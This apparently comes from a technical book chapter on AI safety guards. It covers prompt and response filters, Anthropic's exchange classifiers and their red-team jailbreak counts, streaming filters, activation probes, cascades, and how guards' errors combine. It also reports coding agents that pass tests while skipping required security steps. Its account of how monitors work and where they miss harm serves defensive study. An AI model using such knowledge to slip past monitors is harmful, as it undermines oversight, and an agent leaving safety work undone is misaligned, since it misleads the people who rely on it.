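The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two philosophies for filtering prompts. A "prevent-at-source" filter blocks a risky prompt even if the answer might have been harmless. A "trust-but-verify" filter lets borderline prompts through on the assumption that the served model will answer safely. The Qwen Team suggests this difference explains why public benchmarks disagree more about prompts than about responses.

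The team's own scores fit that explanation. The wide gap between strict and loose modes, already seen on Aegis and OpenAI's benchmark, appears mostly on prompts. For the largest Qwen3Guard, it is 12 to 15 points on three of the seven English prompt benchmarks. On the seven response benchmarks, the largest gap is 6.3 points and the other six are below two. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the scores don't prove that attitudes to risk are the cause.

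Trust-but-verify would have helped the parent in the first example, but a harmful answer reaches the user if both the served model and the output filter fail. Prevent-at-source adds a barrier and saves the compute needed to generate an answer, but it turns away people with legitimate questions. An operator can run both kinds of filter and accept the false alarms of each.

The right balance also changes over time. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it gave the model a deliberately broad biology classifier, which hindered biologists with ordinary questions. Anthropic reasoned that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Over several weeks, it then rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses in more detail.

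### Anthropic's test of an exchange filter

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether judging the prompt and response together makes a system harder to attack. They compared two Anthropic systems designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older system had an input classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and an output classifier built from an even smaller one. The newer system had a single classifier for the whole exchange, also fine-tuned from Haiku 3.5. None of these classifiers is a reasoning guard.

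The team set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Human testers (red-teamers) then looked for jailbreaks that worked across eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of them. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a grading rubric as an unguarded model's answer.

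| | Separate input and output classifiers | One exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Served model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

The rate of vulnerabilities per query fell by about half, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would give two or fewer roughly one time in five. A later exchange-based system, which added a small first-stage classifier to reduce compute, had five in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the first exchange classifier. That makes luck a less likely explanation for the drop, although the classifiers, the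 questions and the payments to testers had also changed.

The two systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because earlier work at Anthropic found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. Classifier size is a bigger concern, because the newer system used a Haiku-sized model to classify responses and the older one used a smaller model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger classifier rather than from giving it the prompt. A fair test of the prompt's contribution would need an output-only classifier of the same size.

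Because it uses a larger model, the exchange classifier also needs about 50% more computation than the older pair. That increase applies to the safeguards, not the whole service. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% of the served model's computation for Anthropic's later design, which sends only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier.

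Cunningham and colleagues made their exchange classifier without special training, by giving their input classifier the response as well as the prompt. It classifies the prompt alone first, so it also serves as an input filter, and then classifies the growing response in batches.

### Checking a response as it appears

Most chatbots show an answer as the model generates it. A filter that waits for the complete response either delays the text or lets the user read it before it has been checked. A streaming filter avoids this by checking the response during generation.

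Alongside the version of Qwen3Guard that generates its verdict as text, the Qwen Team built Qwen3Guard-Stream, also a label-only guard. It has two classification heads, which are small added layers that convert the language model's internal state into probabilities. One head judges the prompt once, at its last token. The other judges the response after every token. For an internal state *h*, each head computes

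*y* = softmax(*W*₂ LayerNorm(*W*₁*h*))

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned weights, LayerNorm rescales the values, and softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The output *y* covers Qwen3Guard's three verdicts. A parallel calculation gives the category of harm.

The filter raises a flag only after it judges two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial, so that one odd token does not stop an answer. If the verdicts for five tokens are safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe and unsafe, the filter raises the flag at the fifth token, and the unsafe verdict on the second has no effect because the third is safe.

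Training such a filter requires a label for every token, and human annotators rarely agree at that level of detail. The Qwen Team generated the labels automatically from responses already marked unsafe or controversial. They cut off each response after a given token and had several language models continue it. If the original Qwen3Guard classified at least 85% of the continued responses as unsafe or controversial, that token became a candidate for the point where the harm begins.

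This step alone would place some labels too early. For example, "Ways to get into a locked car include" is harmless, even if most models would continue it with harmful content. A larger Qwen model therefore judged only the text up to the candidate token. The first token to fail both checks marked the start of the harm, and every later token received the same label.

Judging partial text reduces accuracy somewhat. Average F1 on English responses falls from 83.9 to 81.1 for the 8B guard and from 83.7 to 81.8 for the 4B guard. The Qwen Team describes the typical loss as around two points, but it can be much larger. On one set of multilingual prompts, the smallest guard dropped from 74.8 to 64.4.

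The Qwen Team also measured the timing of the flags. Human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 responses, and the filter's first flag was in that sentence about 86% of the time. Flags came later when a response included the served model's own reasoning, which tends to be long and informal. For those responses, the filter caught the harmful content within 128 tokens in about two thirds of cases. Users may therefore read some harmful text before the flag unless the software holds back the most recent part of the response.

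A guard that generates its verdict as text can also monitor a stream, but less efficiently. In the Qwen Team's simulation, the software sent the whole response so far to the original Qwen3Guard after every 32 new tokens. For a 320-token answer, the guard would run ten times and process 1,760 tokens in total. Saving the guard's intermediate calculations between checks can avoid most of the reprocessing. Anthropic's exchange classifier uses this kind of caching.

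Caching doesn't solve the problem for a reasoning guard, which has to write a new rationale for each check. If a rationale takes 300 tokens, about the length of the full rationales in the NVIDIA experiments, ten checks require 3,000 generated tokens for a 320-token answer. If the guard and the served model generate tokens at the same speed, the answer will be complete before the guard finishes its first rationale. Single-sentence rationales of 15 tokens would reduce the total to 150, but in the same experiments they lost most of the benefit on unusual policies.

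Partial text is also poorly suited to careful reasoning, because the next paragraph may contain a warning or an exception. A reasoning guard is better used to check the finished response, or to recheck text that a faster streaming filter has flagged.

### What happens after a flag

The simplest reaction is to refuse. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal in the Claude API arrives as a normal response with a marker and usually the policy area concerned, such as "cyber" or "bio". It can come before any output or partway through an answer. If it comes partway through, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. Refusal is reasonable when any answer would be harmful, but it is unnecessary in the wasps' nest example, where the question was fine and only the answer was bad.

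In cases like that, the software can have the served model try again. The Qwen Team tested this with CARE, a method that removes the latest text after a flag and steers the model towards a safer continuation. They held back 40 tokens at a time and allowed up to five retries. The share of responses that a larger Qwen model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7% with the served model's reasoning mode off, and from 43.8% to 72.0% with it on. The improvements were also large when WildGuard, a guard from another developer, judged the responses. The retries made users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens without reasoning and 101 with it.

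Ratings of response quality also rose, from 50.0 to 66.4 without reasoning. This is probably weak evidence of better quality in ordinary use, because the baseline safety figures match those from a test set of almost entirely harmful prompts, where a judge may simply prefer a safe answer. Each retry also gives a harmful continuation another chance to get past the guard.

A third option is to send the request to a weaker model, which Anthropic now does for several kinds of request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the outcome depends on the policy area and the model.

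| Reason for the flag | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 may answer instead | Opus 4.8 may answer instead |
| Biology with both peaceful and harmful uses | No switch | Opus 5 answers instead |
| Development of frontier language models | No switch | Opus 5 answers instead |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

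Switching makes sense if the danger depends on how capable the answering model is. A less capable model may still give a researcher something useful while giving an attacker less help. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or choose another model. Developers using Anthropic's API have to turn switching on themselves.

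These filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so a document can trigger a switch to a weaker model even when the user's own message is harmless. A false alarm can affect later exchanges too. In the apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back, and the same document may then trigger the filter again. On the API, later requests that allow switching usually go straight to the weaker model for about an hour.

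As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for refusals that come before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. These categories include biology but not cybersecurity, so legitimate security work presumably triggers the filters more often than legitimate biology work.

Anthropic has also tried weakening answers without telling the user. At launch, Claude Fable 5 still responded to certain requests about developing frontier language models, but hidden measures limited its effectiveness. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, along with complaints from critics that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell them that it won't. In a later revision of the model's system card, Anthropic replaced the hidden measures with a switch to an Opus model. The critics had a strong case, because users who get a poor answer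 from a secretly weakened model can't tell whether a filter was responsible, so false alarms go unreported.

Human reviewers can use context that a guard lacks, but they are too slow for most live conversations. They are better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether to publish a post or approve a large payment. Anthropic also runs verification schemes for whole organisations. One lets organisations that do defensive security work apply for fewer cyber restrictions on some models, and another covers life-science research.

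### Judging what agents do and leave undone

An agent's output may be an action, such as making a payment or deleting a file, and blocking it is not always safe. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car speeding towards an obstacle. The paper introduces ReGuard, a guard that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

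ReGuard borrows its method from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft. The designer first defines a margin ℓ, which measures the distance from failure and becomes negative when failure occurs. In driving, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The safety value of a situation *z* is

*V*(*z*) = max over policies π of (min over times *t* of ℓ(*s*ₜ))

Here π is any way of choosing actions and *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*. *V* is therefore the smallest margin that will occur even if the agent acts as safely as possible. If *V* is negative, failure is unavoidable. ReGuard estimates the same quantity for each proposed action, lets the action through if the estimate is positive, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest value.

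A shopping agent might have a $50 budget, an $80 basket and time to remove only two items before checkout. It fails if the basket is over budget at checkout. The basket holds items costing $20, $15 and $5, plus four at $10. If the agent removes the $5 item first, the lowest total it can reach is $55, by removing the $20 item next. That first removal therefore has a value of −5, and the guard rejects it. Removing the $20 item first allows a final total of $45, so that action has a value of +5. A guard that checks only the immediate result of each action would have no basis for preferring either removal.

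Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a guard modelled on Llama Guard and retrained for a driving simulation. The Llama Guard-style guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger. Cars using it reached their goal no more often than cars with no guard, while ReGuard had the highest success rate. Adding a recovery policy to the Llama Guard-style guard barely helped, because the guard checked only one step ahead and often detected danger too late.

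The shopping results are much weaker evidence. ReGuard kept seven of eight baskets within budget, but so did GPT-4o with no special training, and the small model ReGuard was built from kept five. Training ReGuard also requires a simulator that can show the consequences of actions, and the resulting guard enforces one fixed definition of failure, which an operator can't change by editing a written policy.

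Both of these guards look for dangerous actions, but an agent can also cause harm by leaving something out. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that added a "Remember me" option to a website's login. The feature passed its tests and no single action broke a rule, but the agent never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could still work after it should have expired. They call such a missing step an unfulfilled obligation.

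Such omissions appear to be common. Feng, Zhang and colleagues examined coding runs in which an agent using the model GLM-5.3 had produced working software. They found unfulfilled obligations in 56.9% of the runs and forbidden actions in 30.0%. Another language model assigned these labels, so the exact shares are uncertain. For the main test, two software engineers checked 240 records of agent behaviour, half with unfulfilled obligations and half without.

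Existing guards found almost none of the missing steps. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall among them, at 5.6%, and Llama Guard 3 found none. These guards learned to detect harmful content, so their low scores mostly reflect that the task is new to them. General models did better, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest recall at 49.0%. All the models tested for this effect found fewer obligations when the agent had taken many actions since the earliest obligation arose.

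Feng, Zhang and colleagues then trained ObligationGuard, an 8B model, on 40,000 synthetic examples. The model lists the missing steps directly, and its training targets contained no written reasoning. It reached a recall of 57.5%, but it found the complete list without errors in only 21.7% of cases. It also reported a missing step in about 11% of the records where nothing was missing.

A filter can block a forbidden action before it happens, but it can't be sure that the agent has skipped a required step until the agent tries to finish. Feng, Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the guard at that point and gave its list of problems to the agent, which could continue working. Across 186 coding tasks, the share of solutions that both worked and passed the safety tests rose from 6.5% to 15.1%. Asking the agent to recheck its work without the guard's list raised the share to 8.1%. With the guard's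 advice, the agent fixed 16 of the 39 solutions that had worked but were unsafe, although it broke three others in that group.

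## The time and computation a guard adds

A guard can delay the first word of an answer, delay the last word, and add to the computing bill. These effects don't always increase together, because a guard can use a lot of computation without making anyone wait. A check that takes a few seconds matters little after an agent has worked for half an hour, but a chatbot user will notice the pause.

### How the guard's position sets the wait

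Let *G* be the time the guard takes to return a verdict, *F* the time the served model takes to produce its first word, and *M* the time it takes to finish the answer. Without a guard, the user sees the first word at *F* and the last at *M*.

If the guard judges the prompt before the served model starts, the first word appears at *F* + *G* and the last at *M* + *G*. If the two start together, the software holds the text until the verdict arrives, so the first word appears at max(*F*, *G*) and the last at max(*M*, *G*). In that case, a guard that finishes before *F* adds no delay. A guard that judges the complete response can't start until *M*, and the user sees nothing until *M* + *G*. An asynchronous guard judges text that the software has already shown. The first word still appears at *F* and the last at *M*, but a verdict on the whole response arrives only at *M* + *G*.

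Suppose a reasoning guard writes 300 tokens at 100 tokens a second, so *G* is 3 seconds. The served model produces its first word after 0.5 seconds and finishes after 10.

| When the guard runs | First word (seconds) | Last word (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.5 | 10 |
| Before the served model | 3.5 | 13 |
| Beside the served model | 3 | 10 |
| After the complete response | 13 | 13 |
| Asynchronously | 0.5 | 10 |

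The same 3 seconds of reasoning can delay the first word by 0 to 12.5 seconds. In the worst case, most of the delay comes from waiting for the complete response, so even a label-only guard that took 0.1 seconds would hold back the first word until the 10.1-second mark. A faster guard therefore reduces an output filter's delay only slightly unless it can also check the response in parts.

Running the guard at the same time as the served model wastes some computation, because the served model starts answering prompts that the guard then blocks. The waste is small if the guard blocks one prompt in a thousand. Asynchronous review has a more serious drawback, since the user may have read and copied a harmful answer before the verdict arrives. This makes it a poor defence against a single answer that is dangerous by itself, but it suits harms that build up over many exchanges, where the operator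 can still end the conversation or suspend the account.

### The cost of a cascade

Most chatbot exchanges are plainly harmless. An operator can save computation by screening everything with a cheap guard and sending only suspicious exchanges to a better one, an arrangement known as a cascade. Suppose the first guard costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first sends on a share *p* of the traffic. Every exchange incurs the first cost and a share *p* also incurs the second, so the average cost is

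*C* = *c*₁ + *pc*₂

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade to reduce the computation their exchange classifier required. The first stage used about a third as much computation as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage's computation, *c*₂, is 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that average, which is the share the paper reports.

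By this formula, the cascade uses 2.3 times less computation than running the second stage on everything. The paper reports a larger reduction, 5.4-fold, but measures it against the original exchange classifier. The new second stage used a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran on more efficient software. Updating that classifier alone reduced computation about threefold, which leaves a factor of only 1.8 for the cascade. This differs from 2.3 because the formula's inputs are approximate, but both factors are smaller than the reduction from updating the classifier.

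The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one only adds some computation, while a false alarm at the second stage leaves a user without an answer. The team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal test data.

A cascade changes the average delay in the same way. If the first guard takes 0.1 seconds, the second takes 3 seconds, and 10% of exchanges go to both, the average delay is 0.4 seconds, but 90% of exchanges are delayed by 0.1 seconds and the other 10% by 3.1 seconds. The longer delays mainly affect people whose harmless questions look suspicious, such as a nursing student asking about overdoses.

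By the same formula, halving the escalated share to 5% would reduce computation only from 0.43 to 0.38, whereas a first stage that required no computation would reduce it to 0.10.

### Probes that reuse the served model's work

A first stage can be almost free if it reuses computation that the served model has already done. For every token it reads or writes, a language model computes a large set of internal values called activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as its input. At token *t* it computes

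*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *a*ₜ + *b*)

where *a*ₜ is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

A linear probe takes one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

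A probe that monitors a response during generation must produce a score at every token, but the training labels cover only whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, because one of the two answers is labelled harmful.

The team fixed this by weighting each token in the training loss, with a weight that grows exponentially with the probe's score for harm. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless count for very little, so it can rate the shared paragraph as safe with little penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large penalty, which suits a streaming filter because a single alarm can cut off an answer. The team also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token could not trigger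 a flag. Each change helped, and using both worked best.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks were not used to train the classifiers. With every guard set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as the second-stage one, although it also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the second-stage classifier worked better than using either alone. Their mistakes tended to differ more than those of the two classifiers did.

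The final system runs a probe on all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores for each escalated exchange, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Since the probe takes almost no computation, the cascade formula gives an average of 0.055*c*₂, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43*c*₂. The paper also reports a roughly eightfold reduction. Here are its figures for all four systems.

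| System | Computation (oldest system = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The last system uses less than one-fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic reports that it adds an overhead of about 1%, assuming Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The first classifiers Anthropic published in 2025 added 23.7%. These percentages depend on the served model as well as the guard, so the same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that takes less computation to run.

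Anthropic also compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the 2025 classifiers. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during which the system ran in shadow mode, recording what it would have refused without acting on it. The improvement looks smaller in the table, where the team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems just before it. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic the system flagged, including any truly harmful requests, so it isn't strictly a false-positive rate.

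In about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no jailbreak that worked on all eight forbidden questions. At the earlier cascade's rate, that many attempts would produce one or two vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The result is good evidence that the large saving didn't weaken the defence much, but poor evidence that the final system is stronger than the earlier cascade.

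A company that rents a served model through an API usually can't see its activations, so it can't use a probe. Each new served model also needs a newly trained probe, because its activations are different. None of these classifiers is a reasoning guard, but the cascade formula also applies when the second stage is one. Screening with a first stage that takes little computation then saves even more, because *c*₂ is so much larger.

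### How OpenAI runs its reasoning guard

OpenAI uses such a cascade with Safety Reasoner, the internal guard it based gpt-oss-safeguard on. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall to find content on the topic. Safety Reasoner then checks that content against a detailed list of categories to determine how the system should respond.

As Cunningham and colleagues point out, OpenAI's first-stage classifiers look for a topic, while Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. A topic filter is simpler to build, but the share of traffic it sends to the reasoning guard depends on what people talk about. Biology may be a small part of a general chatbot's traffic, but on a biology tutor nearly every exchange would go to the guard, and the cascade would save almost no computation.

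OpenAI varies the timing of the review as well. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. In some other cases it runs asynchronously, so users get a quick response and OpenAI can still intervene if the guard finds something unsafe. OpenAI doesn't report how long the delay is or how often harmful text reaches a user before OpenAI intervenes.

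Safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computation in some of OpenAI's launches. This adds 19% to the computation used for everything else, far more than the 1% Anthropic reports for its probe and classifier. The figures cover different products and a different range of harms, so the difference between them doesn't show how much computation reasoning alone adds. OpenAI treats the high figure as partly temporary, because it often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of computation, then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks occur in practice.

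### Making the reasoning shorter

A cascade reduces how often a reasoning guard runs, but an escalated exchange still has to wait for the whole rationale. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports timings for a version of GuardReasoner-8B on one H100 data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The guard took 4.4 seconds and generated 289 tokens per query. Llama Guard 3, a label-only guard of the same size, took 0.11 seconds, so the reasoning guard took 40 times as long.

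Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA report a much smaller increase in time. Their label-only guard took 0.019 seconds per item, and unrestricted reasoning added 170.7%, for a total of about 0.051 seconds. A single user would wait longer than that for a 300-token rationale, because the team ran many items at once on eight GPUs and reported the average time per item. That average measures throughput, so it is more useful for estimating an operator's computing bill, while the 4.4 seconds is closer to what one person would wait.

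Sreedhar and colleagues shortened the guards' reasoning by fine-tuning them on shorter rationales. DeepSeek-R1's original rationales averaged 15 sentences, and the team had the model rewrite them within limits of one to ten sentences. With one sentence of reasoning, the overhead fell from 170.7% to 34.9%, or about 0.026 seconds per item. The saving in waiting time should be larger, because at 100 tokens a second, 15 tokens take 0.15 seconds and 300 tokens take 3 seconds.

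One sentence of reasoning was not enough for unusual policies. A dual-mode guard can instead switch between full reasoning and none. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest leaving reasoning off while the policy matches the one used in training and turning it on for a new or altered policy. Reasoning would then rarely add time and computation for a company with a single stable policy, but it would do so most of the time for a platform where every customer writes its own rules.

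Another approach keeps the intermediate steps but stops writing them as words. A language model normally turns its internal state into a word, then takes that word as its next input. In CoLaGuard, the guard that Sai and colleagues developed, the internal state itself becomes part of the next input. The guard performs six of these hidden steps and then outputs its labels. At each step, the input before a final learned adjustment is

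*e* = α*h* + (1 − α)*m*

where *h* is the previous internal state and *m* is an average of the model's representations of the likeliest next words, weighted by their probabilities. The second term is there because the original model learned to take words as input, and raw internal states look quite different. Training lowers α from 1 to 0.6.

CoLaGuard is first trained as an ordinary reasoning guard that writes out the GuardReasoner rationales. Training then replaces one more written step with hidden steps at each stage, and a last stage removes any text left in long rationales. Sai and colleagues chose six steps because about 80% of the training examples had six or fewer.

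| Guard (8B) | Time per query | Tokens per query | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, with written reasoning | 4,408 ms | 289 | 83.77 |
| CoLaGuard, with hidden reasoning | 342 ms | 13 | 83.78 |
| Llama Guard 3, label only | 111 ms | 4 | 75.55 |

CoLaGuard was 12.9 times faster than GuardReasoner with the same F1. It also led Llama Guard 3 by eight points. Sai and colleagues interpret this lead as evidence that reasoning improves accuracy, but the two models were trained on different data. Na trained smaller models on the same examples with and without rationales and found no such gap.

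Some evidence suggests that the hidden steps improve the guard's performance. When Sai and colleagues removed all six from the finished guard, F1 fell to 80.92, and it rose steadily as they put the steps back. But the guard had learned to depend on those steps, so the drop doesn't show how well a guard trained without them would do. A version that used only the internal state, without the average over likely words, reached 81.82.

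Hidden reasoning also removes the readable rationale, which is one of the main reasons to use a reasoning guard. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that biases learned from the training rationales may become harder to detect. They tested only standard harm categories and left broader policies to later work, so it is unclear whether CoLaGuard keeps the benefit of reasoning on custom policies.

Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, let the guard stop early when it is confident. SingGuard, a guard for text and images from the Chinese company Ant Group, always begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe". In its hybrid mode, software computes the confidence in that first verdict as

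*s* = *P*(first verdict) / (*P*(safe) + *P*(unsafe))

If *s* reaches a chosen threshold, the guard stops at its first verdict. Otherwise it checks the policy rule by rule and gives a final verdict, which can overturn the first. With a threshold of 0.95, a guard that gives "safe" a probability of 0.72 and "unsafe" 0.18 has an *s* of 0.80, so it goes on to reason.

A guard's reasoning is worth generating only if it can change the verdict. Bai and colleagues warn that, after ordinary fine-tuning, a guard may just generate reasoning that justifies its first answer. They therefore added a reinforcement learning stage that rewards the final answer but excludes the first word from the update. In fast mode, the guard gives a verdict and category without reasoning, while in slow mode it always reasons.

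| SingGuard mode | Seconds per item | Accuracy on changing policies | F1 on text prompts | F1 on text responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.43 | 72.0% | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| Hybrid | 0.67 | 73.8% | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Slow | 7.28 | 74.2% | 87.9 | 87.0 |

Full reasoning takes about 17 times as long as fast mode. It adds 2.2 points on policies that change from case to case but slightly lowers the score on text responses. Hybrid mode gets most of the gain for an extra 0.24 seconds on average. If cases that stop early take as long as in fast mode, the hybrid average implies that about 4% of cases went on to full reasoning. Even if early stops took no time, the share could not exceed about 9%. Each case that went on to full reasoning would take around 7 seconds.

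Hybrid mode is a cascade inside one model. The guard reasons further only when its confidence in its first verdict is low, so the method depends on a reliable confidence score. Bai and colleagues caution that the score may be unreliable on unfamiliar material. If the guard misjudges a case under a new rule with high confidence, it will stop before the reasoning that might have corrected the error. But reasoning on every case, as slow mode does, didn't solve this problem. When a new rule made previously acceptable content a violation, slow mode was right 57.0% of the time, hybrid mode 56.3% and fast mode 54.2%.

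### The cost of grading answers in training

During training, no user is waiting, so a slow guard matters only because it occupies machines and can leave others idle. But it has many answers to grade, because the reinforcement learning methods described earlier compare several answers to each prompt, and every answer needs a score.

The clearest figures come from general-purpose judges, not safety guards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on scores from reasoning judges of similar size. Training used four machines with eight A100 GPUs each, and the judges used another four of these machines. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so grading used about 3,840 GPU-hours, as much as the training.

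Grading takes this much computation because a judge's rationale can be as long as the answer it grades. Liu and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens and judges' outputs to 4,096. They also trained judges on reasoning of different lengths and measured how well the judges' scores agreed with those of a much larger reference model.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with the reference model (100 = perfect) |
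|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

The high-effort judge wrote almost five times as much as the medium-effort one for 3.3 more points of agreement. The difference was larger in training, where the high-effort judges produced better models on average than the medium or low-effort ones, as scored by the reference model. An operator who chose a grader by its agreement score alone might therefore cut reasoning that would have improved the trained model. Safety guards may need less reasoning than these judges, which scored answers for general quality, but a rationale short enough for a filter may not be good enough for a reward.

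Comparing answers in pairs takes even more computation. For eight answers to a prompt, a judge runs eight times if it scores them separately, 28 times if it compares every pair, and 56 times if it sees each pair in both orders. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. Liu and colleagues found that training with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long on the same machines, so they ran no larger experiments with it. A guard that judges each answer separately avoids this extra computation.

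Grading should take a smaller share of the computation when the trained model is much larger than the judge, because producing each answer then takes more. Grading also ends when training does, whereas a filter uses computation for as long as the service runs. At the speed Sreedhar and colleagues measured, also on A100s, their reasoning guard could check about 34 million exchanges in 3,840 GPU-hours. A service with a million exchanges a day would reach that total in about five weeks.

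## How a guard's errors pass through a pipeline

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. A guard with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 900 of the harmful exchanges. It also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%.

If the operator blocks everything the guard flags, about 11 harmless exchanges go unanswered for every harmful one it stops.

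A second guard can clear most of the false alarms. Suppose it rechecks every flag with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first guard's. It confirms 855 of the 900 correct flags and about 100 of the 9,990 false alarms. Precision rises to about 90%, but missed harmful exchanges also rise, from 100 to 145.

Anthropic's cascade shows the same narrowing on real traffic. The escalation and refusal rates that Cunningham and colleagues measured imply that its second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received. These rates don't measure recall in ordinary traffic, which would require finding the harmful exchanges the system let through.

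### Rules for combining guards

Let *m* be the share of harmful exchanges that a guard misses and *f* its false-positive rate. If two guards make independent errors and either one can block an exchange, then together they have

miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) ≈ *f*₁ + *f*₂

If any one of several filters can block an exchange and their errors are independent, their miss rates multiply and their false-positive rates roughly add up. Five such filters, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would block about 4.9% of harmless exchanges.

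In a cascade, both guards have to flag an exchange before the system blocks it, which gives

recall = (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂)

false-positive rate = *f*₁*f*₂

The second guard in a cascade receives only the exchanges that the first guard flags, so if the first guard misses 100 harmful exchanges, even a perfect second guard cannot catch them. Operators therefore set the first guard's threshold low. If the first guard in the example ran at 99% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, the cascade would catch about 940 harmful exchanges instead of 855, but its false alarms would rise from 100 to about 1,000 and its precision would fall to 48%.

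### When guards make the same mistakes

These rules assume independent errors, which is optimistic. A nursing student's question about overdoses may look suspicious to both guards for the same reason. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact chance that two guards both miss a harmful input:

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two guards' misses. At ρ = 0, only the product remains. The same formula with *f* in place of *m* gives the chance of a shared false alarm. The table applies the formula to the two guards from the first example.

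| Arrangement | Correlation of errors | Harmful caught (of 1,000) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guard alone | – | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Either guard can block | 0 | 995 | 19,880 | 5% |
| Either guard can block | 0.5 | 962 | 14,935 | 6% |
| Cascade | 0 | 855 | 100 | 90% |
| Cascade | 0.5 | 888 | 5,045 | 15% |

If the two guards' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second guard in the cascade repeats about half of the first guard's false alarms instead of 1%, and most of the gain in precision disappears. Recall improves a little because the guards catch more of the same harmful exchanges. If either guard can block an exchange, correlation reduces false alarms but raises misses from 5 to 38.

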